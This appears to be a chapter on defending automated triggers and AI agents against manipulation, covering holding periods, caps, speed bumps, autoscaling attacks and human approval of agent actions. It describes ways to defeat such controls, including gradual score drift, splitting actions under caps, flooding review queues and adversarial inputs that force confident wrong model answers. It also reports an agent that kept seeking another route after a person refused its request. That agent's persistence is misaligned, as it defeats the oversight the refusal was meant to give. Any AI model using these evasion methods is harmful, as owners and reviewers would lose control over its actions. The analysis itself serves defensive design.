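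Automatic software updates are at the other extreme. Attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new version of a popular component, and a team that installs every new version immediately gets the malicious one too. Waiting a few days usually does little harm, and some tools that fetch these components now have a setting for it. The exception is an update that fixes a security flaw, since attackers can use the flaw for as long as the team waits. Waiting also helps only if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime. Otherwise the malicious code reaches everyone a few days later.

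### Beanstalk: a delay on the wrong quantity

Beanstalk was a blockchain project that issued a digital currency, and its depositors governed it by vote. On 17 April 2022 an attacker won a vote that sent much of its money to a wallet the attacker controlled. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, put the theft at about $77 million.

The project did have a holding period. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency rule, meant for fast repairs, that let a proposal take effect once it was 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. The attacker filed a proposal, waited a day, and then took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same indivisible transaction. The loan briefly gave the attacker about 80 percent of the voting power.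 The attacker then passed the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loan.

The 24-hour delay applied to the age of the proposal, but the share of votes triggered the payout, and the votes had no minimum age. Requiring the vote share to persist for 24 hours would have forced the attacker to control about $1 billion for that long, which is impossible with a loan that must be repaid in the same transaction.

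The waiting day also gave honest members little chance to object. According to Wango and colleagues, the proposal pointed to a program that the attacker had not yet put on the blockchain, so nobody could read its code. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 attacks and incidents at organisations run by token votes, adds that the proposal claimed to donate money to Ukraine. In the delay formula, m was close to zero, so a longer wait would not have helped much.

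Accounts differ on the size of the loss. Feichtinger and colleagues report $182 million in damage and a profit of about $76 million for the attacker. Wango and colleagues write that the whole $182 million went to the attacker, which doesn't match the developers' figure. The difference is probably the project's own tokens, which the developers left out of their count.

A later proposal, Beanstalk's *BIP-35*, moved the delay to the period when voters must hold their votes. It counts only votes that a member held when voting opened and still holds, and a proposal with a two-thirds majority can take effect early only after 24 hours of voting. A borrower would have to keep the loan for at least that long, paying interest and posting collateral.

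Other projects weight each vote by how long its owner has held it. Wango and colleagues propose recording every member's balance in each block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds every few seconds, and taking a weighted sum. Ethereum adds around 7,000 blocks a day, so if the past 30 days were weighted equally, $1 billion held for one block would count for about $5,000. However, honest newcomers have little say for their first month, and long-standing holders gain influence even if they no longer care about the project.

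### Delays need somebody watching

Two cases in the survey by Feichtinger and colleagues show how much a delay depends on the people it is meant to help. In November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying voting tokens in Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned project, then proposed transferring its remaining assets to themselves. One of the founders used the voting period to call for help, and members narrowly voted the proposal down. The attacker had sold the tokens before the vote ended, so under the project's rules anyone could have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did. Days later a different attacker bought enough tokens to outvote the members, and settled for about $10,000.

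At Synthetify, whose members had stopped paying attention, the attacker filed more than 20 junk proposals over two months to see whether anyone would notice. Each vote lasted seven days, and only the attacker voted. The attacker then hid the theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition. The seven-day voting period was longer than Beanstalk's wait, but it did not prevent the theft.

A delay also has to cover every way of taking the action. Wango and colleagues describe the theft of about $70 million from the payment project UPCX on 1 April 2025. Users had to wait 24 to 72 hours to withdraw money, and governance proposals took seven days, but administrators could change the program immediately. The attacker got into an administrator's wallet and rewrote the withdrawal function so that the delay no longer applied.

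### Speed bumps and minimum order lifetimes

Exchanges have tried much shorter delays called speed bumps, which briefly hold an order between its arrival and its execution, usually to protect traders who post prices. When news arrives, fast traders race to accept the old prices before the traders who posted them can withdraw them.

A speed bump that delays everyone equally doesn't change who wins that race. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, tested this with 56 students at the University of Toronto. In each round, three students competed to trade at an outdated price before a computer withdrew it, and they could spend part of their money on speed. The students spent as much on speed when the exchange delayed both them and the computer as they did with no delay, but about 20 percent less when it delayed only them. Longer delays reduced their spending further.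 Whether the delay was random or fixed made no significant difference.

A holding period on an AI score likewise protects the system only if corrections can get through while the action waits. For example, if a system reads its news feed every ten minutes, picks up a false story, waits five minutes and then sells without reading the feed again, it will miss any correction published during the wait.

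The German derivatives exchange Eurex introduced a one-sided speed bump in June 2019. For options on French shares, it added a 3-millisecond delay to orders that would trade immediately, but not to posting or cancelling prices. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, found that the gap between the best bid and offer then narrowed by 15.9 percent, fast traders became less active, and trading volume fell by 5.1 percent.

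Le Moign's other comparisons leave more doubt about the cause. For options that traded on both Eurex and its rival Euronext, the gap narrowed by 8.5 percent on Eurex and by 7.2 percent on Euronext, which had no speed bump. For options that traded only on Eurex, the gap didn't change significantly. Le Moign suggests that competition between the exchanges spread the benefit. Something else may instead have improved trading in the more popular options that year.

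Evidence from other exchanges is mixed. Le Moign cites a study in which spreads fell after the American exchange IEX adopted a delay for all orders, and another in which they rose after a Canadian exchange introduced a random delay that some traders could pay to avoid. This evidence concerns the cost of ordinary trading rather than manipulation. A 3-millisecond delay would have made little difference to Michael Coscia, the convicted futures spoofer, whose rounds of spoofing lasted about two-thirds of a second.

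A minimum order lifetime targets spoofing more directly, because it stops traders from cancelling an order until a set time has passed. The European Union considered a minimum of 500 milliseconds. Under that rule, anyone could have traded against each of Coscia's large orders for half a second, instead of the usual few milliseconds.

Honest traders also cancel orders quickly. Foresight, a British government research programme, reviewed the proposed holding period in August 2012 and found it attractive in concept. But it warned that traders who can't cancel an outdated price lose money to whoever accepts it first, which would give them reason to offer worse prices or none. Foresight's final report doubted that the rule would be a step in the right direction, according to Markets Media's *U.K. Study Rejects EU Plans to Curb HFT*. Foresight had also looked at a kind of rate limit that caps how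 many orders a trader may place for each one that trades. It called this a blunt instrument that might curb some manipulation along with useful trading, and preferred fees for excessive messages and closer surveillance.

The programme also commissioned simulations whose results favoured long-lived orders. In *Minimum resting times vs. call markets and circuit breakers*, Brewer, Cvitanic and Plott simulated traders who arrived at random, each with a private value for the asset. Every ten seconds, another tenth of the traders switched to orders that expired after a millisecond. As more switched, trading slowed and prices spread toward the extremes, because few orders near the middle stayed in the book. When orders lasted longer, prices clustered around the level that balanced supply and demand.

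Traders in this simulation don't change their behaviour in response to the rule, so the simulation can't show them leaving because they fear outdated prices. Brewer and colleagues also cite researchers who concluded from earlier simulations that slowing trade does nothing about the imbalance behind a crash and may drive traders to other exchanges.

### Attacks on automatic scaling

Attackers have learned to exploit delays in the triggers that scale cloud services. A website that scales automatically rents more machines when its load passes a threshold and gives them up when the load drops. *Kubernetes Autoscaling* (Ben David and Bremler-Barr, 2021) describes the yo-yo attack, in which the attacker sends a burst of traffic that makes the system add machines. Adding them takes up to a few minutes, during which the site is slow. Once the machines are running, the attacker stops sending traffic,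 and the owner pays for idle machines until the system removes them. Then the attacker starts again.

Operators add waiting times and separate thresholds to systems that add and remove machines automatically, to keep them from swinging. These work against random changes in traffic, but an adversary can time bursts to fit them. If the system waits ten minutes before removing a machine, a three-minute burst causes ten minutes of waste, and a longer wait would cause more. A shorter wait reduces the waste but makes the site slow more often, because the machines are gone when the next burst arrives. Requiring high traffic to persist before adding machines forces the attacker to keep sending traffic for longer, but it also leaves real customers with a slow site for longer whenever a crowd arrives.

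In *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling*, Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that an attack of this general type could raise traffic intensity fourfold and cut efficiency by a factor of 3.6. A stronger attack sometimes did less harm per unit of effort. They also tested a defence that randomised the decisions to add or remove machines. It lowered charges compared with standard scaling, and almost no additional requests failed.

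Randomness made no clear difference in Khapko and Zoican's trading experiment, but the attackers there only had to be first and had nothing to time. A yo-yo attacker needs to know when the system will react, and so does anyone who wants to keep a push as short as a persistence rule allows.

### Caps on inputs and caps on actions

An input cap limits how much any one source can contribute to the score. When the score is an average of posts, a cap limits repeated posting, which is the adversary's easiest way to move it. In the earlier example, eleven fake posts in ten minutes were enough to bring the mean to the threshold. One account can write all eleven if there is no cap, but the adversary needs eleven accounts if the system counts each account once.

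A cap on the total number of posts the system reads can backfire. If it reads only the 20 newest posts, the adversary needs five fake posts among them instead of eleven among 44, and can get them in by posting last. The adversary can also hide a real warning by publishing enough cheerful posts to push it out of the newest 20.

Input caps do little to protect a language model that reads a whole feed at once, because one alarming item can outweigh all the others. Wang and Saxena already account for a daily limit on headlines per stock when they describe their attacker.

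Caps on actions limit the damage when a model acts on false information. If a cap had limited trades based on any single unconfirmed claim to 5 percent of buying power, the false item that led Wang and Saxena's agent to commit about $16,000 would have led it to commit only $1,000. A simple program outside the model can enforce the cap even if the agent doesn't detect that the item is false.

Feichtinger and colleagues discuss similar limits for organisations run by token votes. One is a fixed cap on what each proposal can spend from the treasury. Another is to hold outgoing payments for, say, 24 hours and reverse them automatically if they break a rule, such as a ceiling on total outflow. They warn that such rules are hard to write correctly.

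A cap doesn't shorten the best delay, because it reduces the cost of an attack and the cost of waiting in the same proportion, and the formula depends on their ratio. But an operator can set a cap without knowing pₐ or m, both of which the adversary influences. A cap also weakens the response to true signals. An agent that may sell only 5 percent of its shares on the first report of a real fraud still holds the other 95 percent as the price falls.

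Combining the two controls reduces this cost. The system can carry out a small part of the action immediately and the rest only when a second independent source confirms the claim or the holding period ends without a denial. A news trader then keeps some of the value of being early, and if somebody refutes a lie within minutes, the owner loses money only on the small part.

### How adversaries adapt

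An adversary who faces a limit on sudden changes can move the score slowly, just as a gradual fall in a share price can avoid a trading pause. Suppose a system discards any reading more than 0.15 above the average of the past hour. If the adversary raises the score steadily by 0.2 an hour, the average rises too, and no reading is more than 0.1 above it. The score can go from 0.40 to 0.55 in 45 minutes without the system rejecting any readings. The operator can prevent this by measuring from a fixed level, or from an average over weeks, but the system will then reject more readings after real changes.

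Holding periods also help less when the manipulation is gradual. Forty-five minutes is plenty of time to refute a report of an arrest, but a company has no claim to deny when many posts slowly become more negative.

An adversary can get around a cap on each claim by splitting one large push into many small ones. If each claim can move at most 5 percent of the agent's buying power, sixteen different false claims can move 80 percent. A daily limit on the total for all unconfirmed claims stops them from adding up this way, but the adversary can then use up the allowance with minor lies and leave nothing for a true report later that day. Reserving part of the allowance for each source helps if new sources are hard to create.

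If a rate limit allows 100 actions an hour and resets its count on the hour, an adversary can trigger 100 actions at 9:59 and 100 more at 10:01. Checking each new action against the count for the previous 60 minutes prevents this. A ten-minute holding period that checks the score only at the beginning and the end has a similar flaw, because an adversary can pass it by pushing the score briefly at those two moments.

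This problem is clearest in votes with a known deadline. Feichtinger and colleagues describe attackers who vote at the last moment, after their opponents have decided they don't need to vote. To counter this, Lido, a large blockchain project, added an extra phase in which members can only vote against a proposal or withdraw their support. Other suggested remedies are extending the vote when a late surge changes the result, or ending it at a random time. An extension also suits an AI score. If the score crosses its threshold in the last minute before a daily decision, the system can wait for more readings before it acts.

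### When waiting does the damage

Some triggers exist because people respond too slowly. If an intruder is copying a company's files, the company loses more of them every minute until the system cuts off the affected computer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives this example and another in which the system must slow a burst of login attempts made with stolen passwords. In such cases d is large, and G is often small because staff can reconnect a computer that the system cut off by mistake.

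Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrongful disconnection costs $2,000 and each minute of a real intrusion costs $1,000. With m still at 1/3, the best delay would be zero even if half of all alarms were attempts to trick the system, because the first minute of waiting would save at most $333 and cost $500. G would be much larger for a hospital's patient records or a factory's control system, where a sudden disconnection can do serious harm.

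Ghanem proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the system may take at full speed and how far they may go. The main requirement is that the organisation can reverse these actions soon enough. Staff review them afterwards. Anything outside the limits waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the system isn't allowed to do it.

Blockchain projects face the same pressure. *Legitimate Overrides* lists 705 thefts and other exploits between 2016 and 2026, with losses of $78.8 billion, and 137 emergency interventions that prevented losses of $2.5 billion. Projects want a way around their own delays because of losses like these, although the totals don't show how much more a faster response would have saved.

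Attackers look for emergency powers that skip the waiting period. Beanstalk's emergency rule let the project repair itself quickly, and UPCX's administrators needed no waiting period for similar reasons. An emergency power is much safer if it can only stop things. When Beanstalk's developers learned of the theft, they paused the whole system and switched off voting. If the emergency rule had allowed only that, the borrowed votes could have shut Beanstalk down for a while but could not have moved its money.

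## Does human confirmation stop it?

A holding period helps only if somebody uses the wait to check the signal. Human confirmation makes that check compulsory, because the system can propose a sale or a suspension but a person has to approve it first. Trades by Robinhood's agents need this approval by default.

A person may have information that the scorers lack. Suppose a false report of a chief executive's arrest pushes the aggregated score past 0.55, and the owner gets a request to approve the sale. The owner may remember that the executive is on stage at a conference that afternoon, or may call the company. Even an owner who does neither may take ten minutes to answer, and the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 was exposed in less time than that.

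Effective review takes time, and the requests must be few enough to read. The owner also needs information that the attacker did not write, because an owner who sees only the agent's summary of the false report is still relying on the attacker's account. Ghanem suggests a quick test, which is that people aren't really reviewing a machine's decisions if the machine is sometimes wrong and they never overrule it.

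### Sending doubtful cases to reviewers

A confidence cut-off reduces the number of confirmation requests, and *JevBreak* tested how well it works under attack. The seven models tested choose from a fixed list of answers and report a probability for each. The 240 test cases covered 16 tasks, such as routing customer complaints and classifying contract clauses. For every case, the attacker tried to force each wrong answer, which made 990 targets per model. The attacker controlled one field of the evidence, as a person who files a complaint controls its text.

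With the cut-off at 0.85, an attack got past the reviewers if it turned a confident decision into a wrong answer that also scored at least 0.85.

| Models | Confident decisions that an attack could turn into confident wrong answers |
|---|---|
| JEV 1.13, JEV 1.14, strands-2B and clef | 0.3 to 4.9 percent |
| decider-4b and gpt-6-luna | about 20 percent |
| GLiNER2.5 | nearly 90 percent |

*JevBreak* describes the cut-off as working on four systems and failing on two. GLiNER2.5, the seventh system, did much worse than those two, so three failures out of seven is a fairer count. Where the cut-off worked, the typical hijacked answer had a probability between 0.61 and 0.75, so it went to a person. GLiNER2.5 typically gave its hijacked answers a probability of 0.99.

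The low figures may be optimistic. Each attack stopped as soon as the model gave the wrong answer and made no attempt to raise the model's confidence in it. An attacker who knew about the cut-off would probably keep going.

The attacks did not try to fool people, and a person who read an altered record would still have given the original answer. Reviewers are therefore a good defence as long as they read the cases. An attacker can prevent that by flooding the queue. Suppose five reviewers handle 50 doubtful cases an hour, spending six minutes on each. If an attacker submits 500 more cases and pushes 66 to 91 percent of them below the cut-off, as the failed attacks did, the queue grows by 330 to 455 cases and reviewers have 36 to 47 seconds per case. A successful attack cost between 0.2 and 2 cents in model calls, while a minute of a reviewer's time costs 50 cents at $30 an hour.

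With a cut-off of 0.95, fewer hijacked answers skip review, but more honest cases go into the queue, and an attacker can add to them by disturbing the model less. A cut-off of 0.70 keeps the queue short, but a hijacked answer with a probability of 0.75 skips review. For GLiNER2.5, a useful cut-off would have to be so high that people would make most of the decisions. The operator can do more by limiting how many places in the queue one account can take, and by having people first review the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, than by moving the cut-off.

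### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Reviewers with plenty of time can also approve something disastrous, as in Citigroup's trading error of 2 May 2022, which involved no attacker. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. That created an order for 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

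The trader checked the size. The field they looked at multiplied the number of units by the price of the index, but the price feed was missing that morning and the software used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader did not scroll down and overrode 646 of the warnings with one click. The other 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the regulator responsible for the safety of banks.

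The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. Another box showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. An algorithm then started selling it in small portions. Other automatic controls suspended most of the orders, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

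The trader discovered the mistake on a risk screen in a different system. It showed a position of minus $800 million, growing quickly, where the trader expected plus $1.075 billion. Neither pop-up had led the trader to notice the mistake, although one displayed the correct value. The risk screen contradicted something the trader already believed, while the long list of warnings did not.

Two monitoring teams could have caught the error too. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders while its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and its email went out 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale.

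The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of a whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the trader's desk did not get one until 11 days after the error.

### How often do people check what they approve?

Software developers are the best-studied approvers of AI actions because coding agents ask them for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether people would catch a dangerous one. To test that, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a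 session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner would, but they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

Players of a browser game did much better. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. Over 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of the dangerous commands. About a third of the commands were dangerous, and the players knew to look for them. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command and did not know what the study was measuring. Most operators are in the testers' position because attacks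 are rare. Ghanem recommends planting test cases among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers find, which would bring them closer to the players' position.

The game also shows that displaying the right information isn't enough. Players approved the most-missed command 65 percent of the time, although the log just above the request showed that the command would send data to an outside address. They also refused some harmless commands in 43 to 59 percent of cases, which would have slowed a real project.

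Many users switch confirmation requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports the agent had permission to do everything without asking, and in 31 the requests were too cryptic to judge.

A refusal may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one person described refusing several requests while the agent kept looking for another way to do the same thing. If a person refuses a bad request 90 percent of the time and the agent asks five times, there is a 41 percent chance that the person will approve at least one. The study also warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or delivery pressure instead of trust. A system that uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking could therefore skip confirmation for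 actions the person doesn't trust it to take.

Trading may be different, because an owner who gets one request a week to sell their own shares has more reason to read it than a programmer has to read the fiftieth request of the day. None of these studies showed a planted news story to a person approving a trade.

### Automation bias and time pressure

An approver usually sees what the system recommends, and people tend to accept it even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced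 readers, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. A trigger that is right on every ordinary day builds the same trust, which an attacker can exploit.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of cases experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice from the AI. A time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

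In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw the photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, answered, and then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3 percent of the time. They relied on the system more when they had less time, and most of them failed to correct its errors, but the increase in accepted errors under time pressure was not statistically significant. Even with the system's help, people were less accurate than the system alone.

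People rely more on the machine when they are hurried, but neither experiment shows that they accept wrong answers more often as a result. Both experiments used images. In the face experiment the photographs disappeared before people answered, whereas someone approving a sale can reread the story.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. On Citigroup's screen, a user could override 646 warnings with one click but had to scroll a lot to read them.

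Ghanem argues that reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* gives this some support. When people answered first and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them, about 84 percent of those who were right kept their answer, and about 59 percent of those who were wrong corrected theirs. But their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who got the advice another way.

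A trading trigger could show the owner the news story and ask whether it is true before showing the score or the proposed sale. This protects the owner from copying the agent's mistake, but a false story can still convince them independently. To guard against that, the owner needs a source the agent did not read.

### Decisions that are too fast for a person

Some damage is done before anyone has read a confirmation request, so Ghanem proposes that a person approve a limited set of reversible actions in advance. A supervisor can stop the system while it runs, and staff audit a sample of its actions.

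Coding tools already do something similar. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting its coding agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited outside access, cut approval requests by 84 percent. The protection depends on the sandbox's settings.

Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample of bounded ones will catch more mistakes than asking a person to approve each one. Nobody has tested this directly. Anthropic's results support half of the prediction, since its testers refused less often as the number of requests increased, but the study had no audit for comparison. An audit finds a mistake after it has happened, so it can replace a refusal only if the organisation can undo the action.

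Somebody also has to check the bounds. Ghanem gives the job to a named owner who is independent of the team that runs the system, and wants a record of who approved each widening. Even a sensible widening can go wrong, as one did at Citigroup. One control there suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved 5 percent from where it stood when the order arrived. In March 2020 a desk that itself monitored orders raised this limit to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the error two years later, in which the control suspended only eight of the orders. A record of who raised the limit would not have changed that, but an expiry date might have, because the limit would have gone back to 5 percent unless somebody renewed the increase.

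Outside supervision was slow to help. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018, and the bank's own auditors had also reported weaknesses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a related finding that permission individual users give an agent in advance may not suit the situation in which the agent later uses it.

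An attack can also stay within the approval rules. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents that need approval for some payments. Splitting one payment into smaller ones always worked when the rules didn't limit the total, and never worked when they did.

A limit on total sales works for a single account but doesn't cap the combined sales of many accounts. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes, no agent sold more than 300 shares, an amount any owner could reasonably approve in advance. Only a broker or an exchange sees enough accounts to limit their combined sales.

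Auditing a random sample of actions is more likely to catch an attack that takes many actions than one that takes a single action. If staff check 5 percent of actions at random, an attack that uses 16 small actions has a 56 percent chance that at least one is checked. If the auditors recognise only half of the bad actions they see, the chance of discovery falls to about 33 percent. An attack that needs only one action has a 95 percent chance of escaping the audit.

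Ghanem's criteria are unclear about the triggers that are easiest to manipulate. Under them, a machine may act within pre-approved bounds if the action is reversible and too urgent for review, but it should only advise if an adversary can shape its inputs and no independent check exists. A sale triggered by public news can meet both sets of conditions, and Ghanem doesn't say which takes priority. If urgency does, attackers can use urgent-looking stories to trigger the sale they want. Otherwise, the agent can't trade alone on breaking news until it has an independent way to check the story.

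### One approver, two approvers, or approval only when it matters

Adding a second approver seems like an obvious improvement. If each one misses a given attack with probability m₁ and m₂, the chance that both miss it is

m₁ × m₂ + covariance

where the covariance measures how much their mistakes overlap. Ghanem uses this relation for software builders and testers, but it applies to approvers too. If each misses half of all attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of attacks get through. If they read the same summary and always make the same mistakes, half get through, as with one approver.

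At the rates in Anthropic's test, two people whose mistakes were unrelated would have refused about 25 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6 percent for one person. The automated check alone would have stopped 89.0 percent. The people refused only 6 commands that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 percent.

A second model still isn't a safe approver in general. Anthropic's commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a false news story can be well written and plausible. In *JevBreak*, all seven models correctly answered 641 of the 990 targets before any attack. Attackers then forced a wrong answer from all seven on 72 of those 641, and from at least one model on every one.

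A second approver is most useful when they have different information from the first. One could judge the story while the other calls the company. Citigroup's monitoring teams had their own data but failed for other reasons, which suggests that the second approver also needs a clear duty to respond before the action goes ahead.

Requiring two approvals also makes it easier to block a justified action. If each approver independently refuses 10 percent of justified actions, together they block 19 percent, and an adversary who wants the system to do nothing has to mislead or delay only one of them.

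| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One approver for everything | A chance to spot any false action | Attention fades as requests accumulate |
| Two approvers for everything | Fewer missed attacks if they have different sources | Twice the work, and one refusal blocks a due action |
| Approval only for large or irreversible actions | Few enough requests to read | Many small actions that add up |

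Asking people to confirm only important actions reduces the number of requests, and there is some evidence that people look harder at bigger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the plans that its agent proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Users may have rejected some of those plans because they preferred another design, not for safety reasons.

How well human confirmation works depends mostly on which actions require it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, attackers still succeeded in 31 percent of simulated sessions when approval requests covered only amounts and new payees. Actions that the rules allowed without asking accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The simulation assumed that each request makes the next approval more likely, and changing that assumption changed which rules performed best. Still, confirmation can't stop an action that doesn't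 require it, so the list of actions that need approval should include small ones that are hard to reverse, such as a transfer to an unfamiliar blockchain account.

The operator must also decide what happens when nobody answers. If silence counts as approval, an attacker can strike at night or on a public holiday, when only a covering team is at work, as it was at Citigroup. Treating silence as refusal lets an attacker block a due action by keeping the approvers busy. Refusal is the safer default for a share sale or a blockchain transfer, but for a loan liquidation, a partial sale within fixed limits would be better.
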